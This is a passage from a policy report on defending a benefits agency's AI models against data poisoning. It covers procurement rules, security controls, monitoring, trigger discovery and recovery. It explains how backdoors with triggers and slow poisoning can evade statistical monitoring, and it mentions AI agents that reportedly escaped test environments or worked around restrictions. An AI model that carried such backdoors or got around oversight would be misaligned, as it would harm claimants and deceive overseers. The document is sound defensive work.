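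The sheet says that adding data cannot help a model that has finished training, but further training on clean data weakened backdoors in some of Souly and colleagues' experiments. An agency that fine-tunes in stages could therefore reasonably use its most carefully checked files last.

### Having several models vote

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend ensembles, in which several different models answer the same question and the system uses the most common answer. Poisoned data may affect only some of the models, so the unaffected models can still determine the final answer if they are in the majority.

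One version comes with a mathematical guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that divide the training data into separate parts and train a model on each. If the benefits agency assigns each claim to one part by its claim number, changing one file can affect only one model. Changing m files can therefore change at most m votes. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the result is safe as long as:

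m < (v_1 − v_2) / 2

Here v_1 is the number of votes for the winning answer and v_2 the number for the runner-up. With 50 models and a vote of 45 to 5, altering up to 19 files could not change the result. To guarantee the same for 200 altered files, the agency would need a lead of more than 400 votes, and therefore at least 401 models. Each model would be trained on about 50 claims, which is probably too few to learn the job well.

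The guarantee covers the worst case, in which a single altered file is enough to corrupt a model, but a backdoor seems to need many more in practice. If the agency trained 11 models on about 1,800 claims each, each model would get an average of about 18 of the contractor's 200 files. In every setting Souly and colleagues reported, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed at least 20 poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time. Dividing the data could therefore defeat the attack, even though adding clean data would not. However, nobody has tested this defense on this kind of backdoor, and another model might need fewer poisoned examples.

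Voting works for a choice between "approve", "refer" and "deny", but not easily for a written explanation. It also fails if the models share a fault. Eleven fine-tuned copies of one commercial model would all inherit any backdoor introduced in that model's pretraining. Models from different vendors would be safer, although the vendors may have trained them on many of the same web pages. NCSC-NZ notes that ensembles are fairly complex and may not be practical for lower-risk uses.

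Differential privacy provides another guarantee. The sheet lists it as a way to protect personal data, but Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have also proposed it against targeted poisoning. It adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. In its basic form, if an outcome has probability P without poisoning, changing k records can raise it to at most:

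e^(kε) × P

A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. If ε is 0.01, one changed record can raise a 10% probability to at most 10.1%, and 200 changed records can raise it to at most 74%. If ε is 1, the upper bound for three changed records exceeds 100%, which makes it meaningless. Making ε small enough to protect against 200 changed records could greatly reduce accuracy.

### What a supplier's certificate covers

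An agency that buys a model can't filter or divide the vendor's pretraining data. The NSA, CISA and FBI tell such buyers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certification that the supplier's systems are free of known compromised data. They also urge caution about using models without such assurances.

The word "known" greatly limits what the certificate proves. A vendor could sign it honestly without ever looking for poison, or after careful filtering that missed 250 documents among billions. The certificate would still require a vendor to disclose a problem it had already discovered, such as training on a batch of hijacked images, and would make someone at the company responsible for the answer.

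A buyer would learn more from test results. The sheet says that model providers should ideally vouch for their filtering methods and supply evidence that they work. A vendor could, for example, add 500 harmless marker documents to its raw web data and count how many remained after filtering. If 60 remained, the filter would have caught 88%. It might catch a smaller share of real poison, because an attacker might disguise it better than the vendor disguised its markers.

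Elsewhere, the NSA, CISA and FBI set a much weaker standard. They describe the most reliable providers as those who assure customers that they do everything possible to prevent poisoning, which any vendor can do. NCSC-NZ recommends choosing models that come with an AI bill of materials, a document listing the sources of the training data and the model's known limitations. A buyer could learn from this document that a vendor used Common Crawl, but not whether any of the comments in Common Crawl were planted.

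Vassilev and colleagues advise treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the rest of the application to limit the harm if an attacker controls the model's output. This precaution does not depend on what the vendor knows.

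## Security controls and contract terms for models that agencies buy and run

The benefits agency can check its claims archive against the original records, but it cannot do the same for the vendor's pretraining data. It has to rely on security controls around the model and on contract terms. Some of these are compulsory, while others are still drafts.

### What an agency must follow

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to meet security standards that NIST writes. Those standards require agencies to choose security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. National security systems follow separate rules. Agencies must also follow OMB's memoranda, and suppliers must meet the clauses in their contracts.

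The rest is advice, including the May 2025 information sheet on training data, MITRE's SAFE-AI framework and two unfinished NIST projects. The NIST projects are the Cyber AI Profile, a guide to cybersecurity risks that involve AI, and a set of overlays that adjust SP 800-53's controls for AI systems.

| Document | Date | Status in late 2026 | Audience | Bearing on poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
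| SP 800-53 | Revision 5, 2020 | Mandatory | Federal agencies | General controls on integrity and suppliers |
| OMB M-25-21 and M-25-22 | April 2025 | Binding; GSA still cited M-25-22 in 2026 | Agencies that use or buy AI | Testing of high-impact uses; limits on training with agency data |
| OMB M-26-04 | December 2025 | Binding | Agencies that buy language models | Information on how developers trained the model |
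| Defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | Law, but suppliers' duties depend on Pentagon rules | The Pentagon and its contractors | Lists data poisoning as a supply-chain risk |
| GSA contract clause | October 2026 | In force; formal rulemaking to follow | Suppliers of language models through GSA | Testing, notices of change and audit trails |
| *AI Data Security* | May 2025 | Voluntary | Organisations that use AI | Ten practices for protecting data |
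| SAFE-AI | April 2025 | Voluntary | Security assessors | Matches AI threats to SP 800-53 controls |
| NIST AI overlays | Outline, January 2026 | No public draft yet | Organisations that use SP 800-53 | Match attacks, including poisoning, to controls |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | NIST is reviewing comments | Any organisation | Priorities for securing AI components |

### How agencies choose controls

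SP 800-53 contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families. AC-06, for example, is the sixth control in the access control family. A number in brackets, as in SI-07(05), marks an enhancement that strengthens the basic control. Many controls leave details for each agency to fill in, such as how often to run a scan.

Agencies generally choose controls through NIST's Risk Management Framework. Kressel and colleagues list its seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. The benefits agency categorizes its system by rating the harm that would follow if someone exposed, altered or blocked access to its data. The rating of low, moderate or high determines the baseline, a starting set of controls that the agency then adjusts. After the assessment, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

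Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI because NIST had not adapted the catalogue to AI. They divide a system into its environment, AI platform, model and data, and choose controls for each threat in each part. At the benefits agency, an assessor worried about the claims archive would ask who can edit the decisions (data), whether the deployed file is the one that training produced (model), who can change the training software (platform) and who can log in to the servers (environment). The assessor would then record the remaining risk.

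The method makes it harder to overlook the training data. But for each risk, it requires a control in only one of the four parts, so an assessor could list a server password as the control for poisoned web text.

Kressel and colleagues also warn that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the agency must treat the model itself as sensitive. The benefits agency would therefore have to guard its fine-tuned model as carefully as the medical records in the archive.

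### An integrity control applied to a model

SI-07 is the catalogue's main control on the integrity of software and information. An agency must use tools that detect unauthorised changes to the items it names, and must respond to any changes it finds with actions it has specified in advance. The standard doesn't prescribe the items or the actions.

If the benefits agency names only its claims software, it could satisfy an assessor without checking the model. To cover the model, it has to name the training files, the fine-tuned parameters, the settings and the policy manuals. It might check them before every training run and whenever a server loads the model. SI-07(05) adds an automatic response, such as refusing to load a file that has changed.

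These checks would stop an intruder who replaced the model file. They might not catch the contractor who altered 200 decisions, because the contractor had permission to edit those files. The agency can fix this with a rule that nobody preparing the archive may change a decision. An altered "deny" then counts as an unauthorised change, and a comparison with the original records will detect it. SI-07 allows this, but an agency that associates integrity only with intruders and malware may not think to do it.

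With a commercial service, only the vendor can check the parameters. The agency can apply SI-07 to its own instructions, manuals and software.

### A supply-chain control applied to training data

SR-04, the provenance control, requires an agency to document, monitor and maintain a valid history of the systems, components and associated data that the agency chooses to cover. NIST does not include SR-04 in the low, moderate or high baseline, so an agency has this protection only if it adds the control itself.

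For the benefits agency's fine-tuned model, the history would list the vendor's model and version, the date of the archive export, the contractor, everyone who revised the files, and the training run that produced the finished model. If staff later found a suspicious approval, they could work out which versions of the model had trained on that file.

The history is much less useful for pretraining data. A vendor could record the address of every web page and the date it collected each one, but if a stranger had posted a poisoned comment on a page, even an accurate record would identify the website and not the commenter. SR-11, which covers the authenticity of components, can help an agency reject a counterfeit copy of an open-weight model, but a genuine copy of a poisoned model would still pass.

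### What NIST's AI overlays add so far

NIST's overlays are meant to help agencies apply these general controls to AI. An annotated outline from NIST (2026) shows the method for predictive models. NIST matches attacks from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls, notes which of them an agency with a moderate-impact system should already have, and then tailors controls to the AI system. Tailoring can change a control's requirement, suggest a value where the control leaves a blank, or expand its accompanying discussion.

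All 11 worked examples in the outline expand the discussion, but none changes a requirement. Only one suggests a value, under which an agency would run vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at intervals based on risk.

Some of the added discussion would be useful to the benefits agency. Under CM-04, which covers the effects of planned changes, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. That would give the agency a reason to repeat its tests before raising the temperature, since a higher temperature could bring out a backdoor.

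Only one of the 11 discussions, the one for SI-04(02) on automated monitoring, mentions poisoning by name. Under that control, tools should identify attempts to poison a model. A tool could flag an unfamiliar account that edited the archive, but it would have more trouble detecting the contractor's edits, which come from the expected account during working hours. SI-07, SR-04 and SR-11 appear only in a list of possible additions, with no advice yet on applying them to a model.

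In one of the outline's two scenarios, an employer uses a model to screen job applications and updates it using the results of interviews and hires. This closely resembles the benefits agency's position, because job applicants, like claimants, are members of the public whose text later becomes training data.

The project is late. NIST hoped to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 and lists nothing newer than the outline. The main change since the outline has been the project's name, which NIST altered to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence".

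The overlay for predictive models would cover the benefits agency's fraud scorer, and the next volume, on generative models, would cover the agency's claims assistant. Separate volumes will cover developers and agents, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The developers' volume could matter most for pretraining data, which an agency's own controls do not reach. All of the overlays will be optional, and NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find relevant.

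The Cyber AI Profile is also unfinished. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes it as a nonbinding addition to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The framework organises security work by outcomes, such as protecting data or recovering from an incident. The profile should therefore help managers set priorities, while the overlays will cover specific controls.

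NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. It had planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026, but its renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### What OMB requires

OMB issued its two main AI memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, monitor them and provide human oversight. A system that recommends benefit decisions would almost certainly count as high-impact. The gaps in the 2025 inventory showed that agencies have not always complied.

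M-25-22 covers purchasing, and its requirements include contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. These terms mainly protect the agency's privacy, but they also prevent the agency's own tampered files from spreading into models that other customers use. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of its contract terms, still relied on M-25-22.

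M-26-04, from December 2025, comes closest to requesting information about training data, though its purpose is to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), vendors must provide information about how developers built, trained or modified a model. But Edwards notes in *White House AI Action Plan* (2026) that agencies should avoid forcing vendors to disclose model weights and other sensitive technical information.

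Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for these requirements in October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* adds that one template allows for differences in the available information, depending on a contractor's role and its relationship with the developer. A reseller may be able to pass on only what the developer has already published.

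The Vanguard USA also notes that a vendor selling someone else's model may have to disclose its own fine-tuning and filters. An agency would then know that the vendor had modified the model and what to ask next, but not whether the training data was clean.

### What suppliers owe under the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the government. Its clause for large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when the language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The benefits agency's assistant would qualify if the agency bought it through GSA. Despite that title, GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations and plans formal rulemaking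 later, so it is not yet a final rule. GSA (2026) instructs its acquisition staff to follow the deviation.

The right to test may be the most useful contract term. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The benefits agency could use this right to test the model on claims with many spellings of each clinic's name. If it found a suspicious pattern, it could stop using the model without having to prove an attack.

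Contractors must also report certain changes within seven days, including material changes that weaken safety guardrails or make outputs less truthful. This would help if a vendor knew about the problem, but a backdoor from pretraining might not show up in the vendor's tests. The vendor could then replace one version with a poisoned one and believe it had nothing to report. The benefits agency should negotiate for notice of every new version, whatever its expected effect.

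MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes further duties for contractors. If a system retrieves documents or takes actions, the contractor must supply a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail. The benefits agency could use these to see which manual pages the model received before a strange approval. Contractors must also report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery. They may not train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it, so the agency would have to authorise its own fine-tuning in the contract and could limit it to a private copy.

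Contractors must make best efforts to vet subcontractors that work on the system. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors can rely on subcontractors' attestations and existing certifications, and that a company reselling someone else's model may depend on the developer for information. These terms may cover a company that the vendor hires to prepare the claims archive, but if the benefits agency hires that company separately, the agency will need equivalent terms in that contract.

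MeriTalk also reports that contractors must use American systems as far as possible and disclose changes made at a foreign government's request. These terms address deliberate interference by a supplier or its government. They give little protection against planted web text, since an American developer can collect the same poisoned page as a foreign developer.

ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, from March, would have required contractors to disclose their training methods and the system's limitations. Neither Will nor MeriTalk lists this requirement in the final clause.

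According to Will, the final clause does not require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements down to models whose developers publish their architecture, weights, code and data. Models with only published weights do not get this exception. The distinction is sensible because published data lets outsiders check the text itself for poison.

Congress has addressed poisoning more directly for the Pentagon. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, and the Pentagon is to apply it to contractors through its procurement rules. A supplier's duties, including any evidence it must provide about training data, will depend on how the Pentagon writes those rules.

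### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

Least privilege, AC-06 in the catalogue, can reduce the damage from a backdoor even if the agency never finds it. It means giving every person and program only the access they need. NIST's outline applies this to models and training pipelines, and suggests giving each service its own account with access only to particular datasets, files and computers.

At the benefits agency, the account that runs the model should not be able to change the claims archive. Otherwise, a poisoned model could add its own bad decisions to the next round of training. The training program should be able to read the archive and produce a new model, but not deploy it.

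Permissions matter more if the agency turns its assistant into an agent. Allied security agencies issued voluntary guidance on such systems, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, in April 2026. A cautious set of permissions for the claims agent might look like this:

| Action | Allowed? | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current claim and the policy manuals | Yes | Not needed |
| Read other claimants' files | No | Not applicable |
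| Save a draft recommendation | Yes | A caseworker makes the decision |
| Send a letter to the claimant | Only after approval | A caseworker reads the letter first |
| Start a payment | No | Staff use a separate payment system |
| Run commands or contact outside addresses | No | Not applicable |

The surrounding software has to enforce these limits. An instruction telling the model not to start payments is only text in its input, and a backdoored model may not follow it. If the payment system rejects requests from the model's account, the model's output cannot start a payment, even if the claim contains a trigger.

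If an agent with these permissions had a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, it could still generate the attacker's command, but the software would not run it. Some agents need to run commands to be useful. The agency could run those agents on a temporary machine that can connect only to approved addresses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists similar measures in voluntary federal practices from October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

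Least privilege does much less to protect the ordinary claims assistant, which already has almost no permissions. The attacker wants the assistant to recommend a decision, which is what the agency bought it to do, so the main protection is the caseworker.

### How much human approval helps

Suppose an attacker files 50 fraudulent claims containing the misspelled clinic name, and the backdoor works 95% of the time. The model will wrongly recommend about 48 approvals. If caseworkers catch a share c of the bad recommendations, the expected number of wrongful approvals is:

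50 × 0.95 × (1 − c)

If they catch 80%, between nine and ten claims get through, but if they catch only 30%, about 33 do. The lower rate is quite possible in a busy office, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion when it is usually right. Kressel and colleagues include this tendency, called automation bias, in the list of AI risks they reproduce from NIST.

The agency could measure c by giving caseworkers 100 old claims with deliberately wrong recommendations, mixed in with normal work, and counting how many they correct. It would need to make sure that no payments are made on these test claims. If caseworkers correct too few, they could record their own provisional decision before they see the model's. That would take longer and remove some of the model's benefit, so the agency might require it only for expensive claims.

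A limit on volume can also help, and staff would not need to know the trigger to use it. If the clinic normally files about four claims a week, the agency could let the model assist with eight a week and send any others to caseworkers without a recommendation. Only eight of the 50 fraudulent claims would reach the model, and with caseworkers catching 80%, the backdoor would cause one or two wrongful approvals instead of nine or ten. The attacker could respond by spreading the claims over several weeks or clinics, but this takes more work and gives staff longer to notice.

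### Expanding use gradually

Before caseworkers see any recommendations, the agency could run the model on 500 current claims and compare its output with the decisions staff made without it. Like any random sample, these claims would probably include a trigger that is a common phrase but not one that is a rare misspelling.

A trial at another agency is a poor substitute, because the trigger may be a term that only the benefits agency uses.

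Gradual deployment limits the damage from a backdoor that activates early. If the agency starts with one office and keeps its old process running elsewhere, it can return to that process without delaying every claim in the country. Gradual deployment cannot stop an attacker who waits until the agency relies on the model for every claim.

### Buying a model whose data nobody outside can check

A serious objection is that the required controls may not reveal a poisoned model. The benefits agency cannot inspect a closed model's training data, and a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests. An official who signs off on the system because it has those controls may be confirming only that the paperwork is complete. Kressel and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe models as "essentially opaque" and say vendors do not characterise their training data well.

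I̶n reply, a defender of the purchase can point out that the agency does not need a clean model to have an acceptable system.

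## Monitoring, investigating and replacing a poisoned model

An agency that accepts a model it can't fully check needs a way to notice when the model does harm and a plan for replacing it. The first warning will probably be a shift in the agency's statistics or one recommendation that looks wrong to a caseworker.

### Telling drift from an attack

Models often get worse without any attacker. The NSA, CISA and FBI use the term data drift for changes in the statistical properties of the data that a deployed system receives. If a new illness appeared, for example, the benefits agency would receive claims unlike any in its archive, and the model might handle them badly. In their 2025 sheet, the agencies give the rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

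The reasoning is that drift usually starts with small losses of accuracy, whereas attackers often want a large effect quickly. That fits a saboteur who wants to make the model useless. But innocent changes can also be abrupt. One of the sheet's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, and a vendor's new model version can change results overnight.

A dormant backdoor causes neither kind of change, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Even a backdoor in use may be hard to detect. Suppose the benefits agency handles 1,000 claims a week and the model recommends approving 60% of them. By chance alone, that rate typically moves by about 1.5 percentage points from week to week. If an attacker files 50 extra claims in one week and the backdoor makes the model recommend approving 95% of them, the overall rate rises to 61.7%, which is hard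 to distinguish from normal variation.

The same 50 claims would stand out in a count for each clinic, since this clinic normally files about four a week. But monitoring each clinic separately would also produce more false alarms. If the test gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, weekly checks of 2,000 clinics would give staff about two false alarms to investigate every week.

Slow poisoning can look just like drift. The sheet recommends retraining regularly on current data, which gives a patient attacker repeated chances to corrupt it. Suppose the agency retrains every quarter on its whole archive, and the corrupt contractor alters only 25 files each time. After two years the archive would contain 200 altered files. If the contractor used no trigger and instead raised the approval rate for one condition by half a percentage point a month, the rate would be six points higher after a year,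 and staff could easily attribute the rise to an ageing population.

The agency can narrow down the cause by replaying a fixed set of old claims. If the model file hasn't changed and its recommendations on the old claims are steady while live approvals rise, the incoming claims have probably changed. If the recommendations on the old claims shift after retraining, the cause is the new training data or the training procedure. The agency should compare each version with both the first and the most recent version it accepted, or it will miss a slow trend. Legitimate new data can also shift the results, so someone still has to check the files behind the change.

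### Rerunning a suspicious case

Suppose a caseworker notices that the model has recommended approving a claim with almost no medical evidence. In ordinary software, an investigator would rerun the claim to reproduce the fault. In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on a workshop it held that May with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, one difficulty the report identified is that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

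The investigator can still learn a lot by rerunning the claim many times. If the first approval was a one-in-100 fluke, 30 reruns have about a 4% chance of producing two or more approvals. If a backdoor works on 30% of attempts, the 30 reruns should produce about nine approvals.

Repeated approvals don't prove poisoning, since the model may just be bad at this kind of claim. But they give the investigator an input that probably contains the trigger, which scanners have to search for. The investigator can replace half of the claim's details with ordinary ones, run it 30 times, and see whether the approvals continue. Repeating this on whichever half matters would narrow a 1,000-word claim to a word or two in about ten rounds, or 300 runs. The method fails if the trigger is a combination of details scattered through the claim.

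All of this requires the exact text that the model received. If the agency stores only a caseworker's summary, someone may already have corrected the misspelled clinic name. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends keeping the instructions, the user's prompt, the settings and the raw output, because the model may never produce that output again. It also recommends recording the model version, the retrieved documents and every tool call. The table shows what each record is for and how much of it an agency can keep when a vendor hosts the model.

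| Record | Use in an investigation | Limits with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Another version may lack the backdoor | Only the vendor can confirm which parameters ran |
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | May contain the trigger | The agency may not see instructions that the vendor adds |
| Settings, such as temperature and seed | Affect how often a fault appears | The agency knows what it requested, but the vendor's software may ignore it |
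| Retrieved documents | A forged manual page can cause the same symptom | The vendor may keep the full results of its own web searches |
| Tool calls and their results | Show what an agent did | The vendor holds the records of tools that run on its servers |
| Raw output | Shows what the caseworker saw | None, if the agency saves it on arrival |

A customer of a hosted model also can't save a copy of the parameters as evidence or record how busy the server was. Participants in the NIST workshop noted that resellers and cloud providers may also hold some of the evidence, and that buying through government channels can make evidence harder to get. They called for contracts with audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. The audit trail that GSA's new clause requires for some systems would help, but it doesn't include the parameters.

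An agency has some records that don't depend on the vendor. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that a hosted agent's step-by-step history stays with the vendor, but the customer's login, cloud and database systems record what the agent did in them. The agent can't rewrite those logs if its account has no access to them.

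The piece also warns that companies often delete such logs after 90 days. It says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of this year's agent breaches, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Investigating poisoning could require keeping records far longer, because someone may have altered a training file years before the trigger first appears. The agency should keep its training records for at least as long as it uses any model trained on them.

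According to MeriTalk, workshop participants raised the privacy problem that keeping every prompt creates. At the benefits agency, the prompts contain medical records. The agency could store each prompt with the claim it came from, under the same access rules, and keep only its hash in the general log.

### Why the October practices leave poisoning out

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate AI agents. The document follows a summer in which several AI companies said their models had escaped from test environments, according to a CyberScoop report cited in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

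The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, security measures or oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. According to the National Law Review, actions caused by prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model therefore count as instructed. If a backdoor made the claims agent send medical files to an outside address, the agency would follow its ordinary cybersecurity procedures instead.

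At the May workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had already separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. It listed data poisoning among the attacks, alongside model theft and supply-chain compromise.

The distinction is reasonable, but responders may not know on the first day which kind of incident they have. An agent that runs a strange command may contain a backdoor, or it may have found its own way around a restriction. Classifying the incident requires an investigation, so the agency should preserve evidence and stop the agent in either case.

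Several of the October practices would help with poisoning anyway. Operators should preserve the model's parameters and the copies saved during training, which an investigator could test to find out when a backdoor appeared. They should also keep records of commands that the surrounding software rejected, because a blocked attempt to contact an unfamiliar address might be the only visible sign of a backdoor. Key facts should be checked both by people and by AI models from outside the suspect model's family, since related models may share training data and therefore the same poison.

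### The guidance NIST plans to revise

The ordinary procedures come from SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. NIST first issued it in 2004 and in April 2025 announced the third revision, which fits incident response into the general Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2025). MeriTalk quotes Internal Report 8621 as warning that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations use them for AI.

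NIST plans to update the guide. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which would cover poisoning, and possibly a Part B on misuse and malfunction. Related guidance would cover incidents involving training data, models and the AI supply chain. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover the history of a model and its data. It has set no deadlines for this work.

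In his workshop slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. That is hard to answer for poisoning because there is no confirmed case in a government system. Meanwhile, an agency can adapt the current guide, as CoSAI did when it matched its own advice to the third revision of 800-61.

### A worked response

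CoSAI's framework includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data, and its general response steps fit the benefits agency's case well. Suppose the investigator finds that the model approves weak claims when they contain the misspelled clinic name and denies them when the spelling is correct.

The agency first has to decide who can switch the model off. In CoSAI's example, an incident commander is accountable for that decision, an AI engineer carries it out, and the legal team advises. An agency that waits for an incident to settle this could lose days while the model continues to recommend approvals.

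Before changing anything, engineers copy the model file, the training archive, the settings, the logs and the database of manual passages. CoSAI puts this step before containment because resetting a system can destroy evidence. The copies must include the poisoned files, which investigators will need if the case goes to court.

The agency then contains the damage by taking the assistant offline. This is safer than only blocking claims with that misspelling, because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their triggers, and there may be a second trigger that nobody has found. CoSAI also suggests lowering the temperature as a short-term measure for simple language models, but in this case that could make the backdoor work more often.

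Next, engineers search the training files for the misspelling and find 200 claims, all marked as approved, although the original records show that caseworkers denied them. To test whether these files caused the problem, engineers train a new copy of the model without them and run the suspicious claims again. If the wrongful approvals stop, they have good evidence that the files were the cause, and the new copy may be able to replace the poisoned model. If the approvals continue, the backdoor may have come from the vendor's model, or the archive may contain more altered files.

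CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack on the repaired system and then restoring service in stages, with closer monitoring. The October practices also recommend replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. At the benefits agency, this would mean confirming that the comparison with original records flags all 200 files. CoSAI's last step is a review within a week or two of resolving the incident.

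### Choosing how to recover

The agency has four main ways to deal with the poisoned model. They differ in cost and in how much confidence each one justifies.

| Option | Main cost | Assurance | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Low, if the agency kept one | Good only if that version predates the poison | Older altered files, or a backdoor in the vendor's model |
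| Retrain from verified data | Moderate for fine-tuning, mostly staff time; very high for pretraining | Strong against the poison that staff can identify | Fraud that the original records don't reveal, or a backdoor in the vendor's model |
| Fine-tune the behaviour away | Low | Weak | A weakened backdoor, or another trigger |
| Withdraw the system | Slower service and more staff | Complete for future recommendations | Wrong decisions already made |

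Rolling back to an earlier version is quick, but the agency needs to know when the poisoning began. If the contractor altered 25 files every quarter for two years, going back one version would remove only 25 of the 200 altered files. The remaining 175 might well be enough to keep the backdoor working. With a hosted model, the vendor may also have retired the earlier version.

The October practices recommend rebuilding from "verified baselines", including the parameters, software and tool settings. A matching hash isn't enough to show that a model file is free of poisoning, because the agency may have saved the file after it was poisoned.

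Retraining is probably the best choice for the benefits agency, because it knows which files were bad and still has the vendor's original model. A program can quickly compare all 20,000 decisions with the original records. Checking whether each decision was right in the first place would take more than 3,300 hours at ten minutes a claim, or about two years of work for one person. The agency might reserve that check for a random sample and for clinics with unusual approval rates.

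Fine-tuning the behaviour away can start as soon as someone knows the trigger. Engineers could add denied claims with the misspelled name to the training data and train until the wrongful approvals stop. A clean test on 300 different triggered claims would then be reassuring about that trigger, but not about any other. Further training can also leave a weakened backdoor in place or make its trigger more precise, and the October practices warn against recovery methods that make later bad behaviour harder to detect. Fine-tuning is best used as a stopgap, with a caseworker deciding every claim before seeing the model's recommendation.

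If the backdoor came from the vendor's pretraining, the agency can't remove it by retraining and has to switch to another model or wait for the vendor to fix this one. A different vendor's model is more likely to be clean than the same vendor's next version, but it may also be poisoned. Until the agency has tested a replacement, withdrawing the system is the only option that reliably stops the harm, and that is practical only if enough staff still know how to process claims without it.

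Replacing the model does not correct the decisions it has already helped to make. If the agency knows the trigger and kept the prompts, a search will find every affected claim in minutes. If it doesn't know the trigger, it can run past approvals through the replacement and review the ones where the two models disagree. The benefits agency approves about 30,000 claims a year, so even if the models disagreed by chance on only 5% of those, caseworkers would have to review 1,500 unaffected claims for each year the poisoned model was in use.
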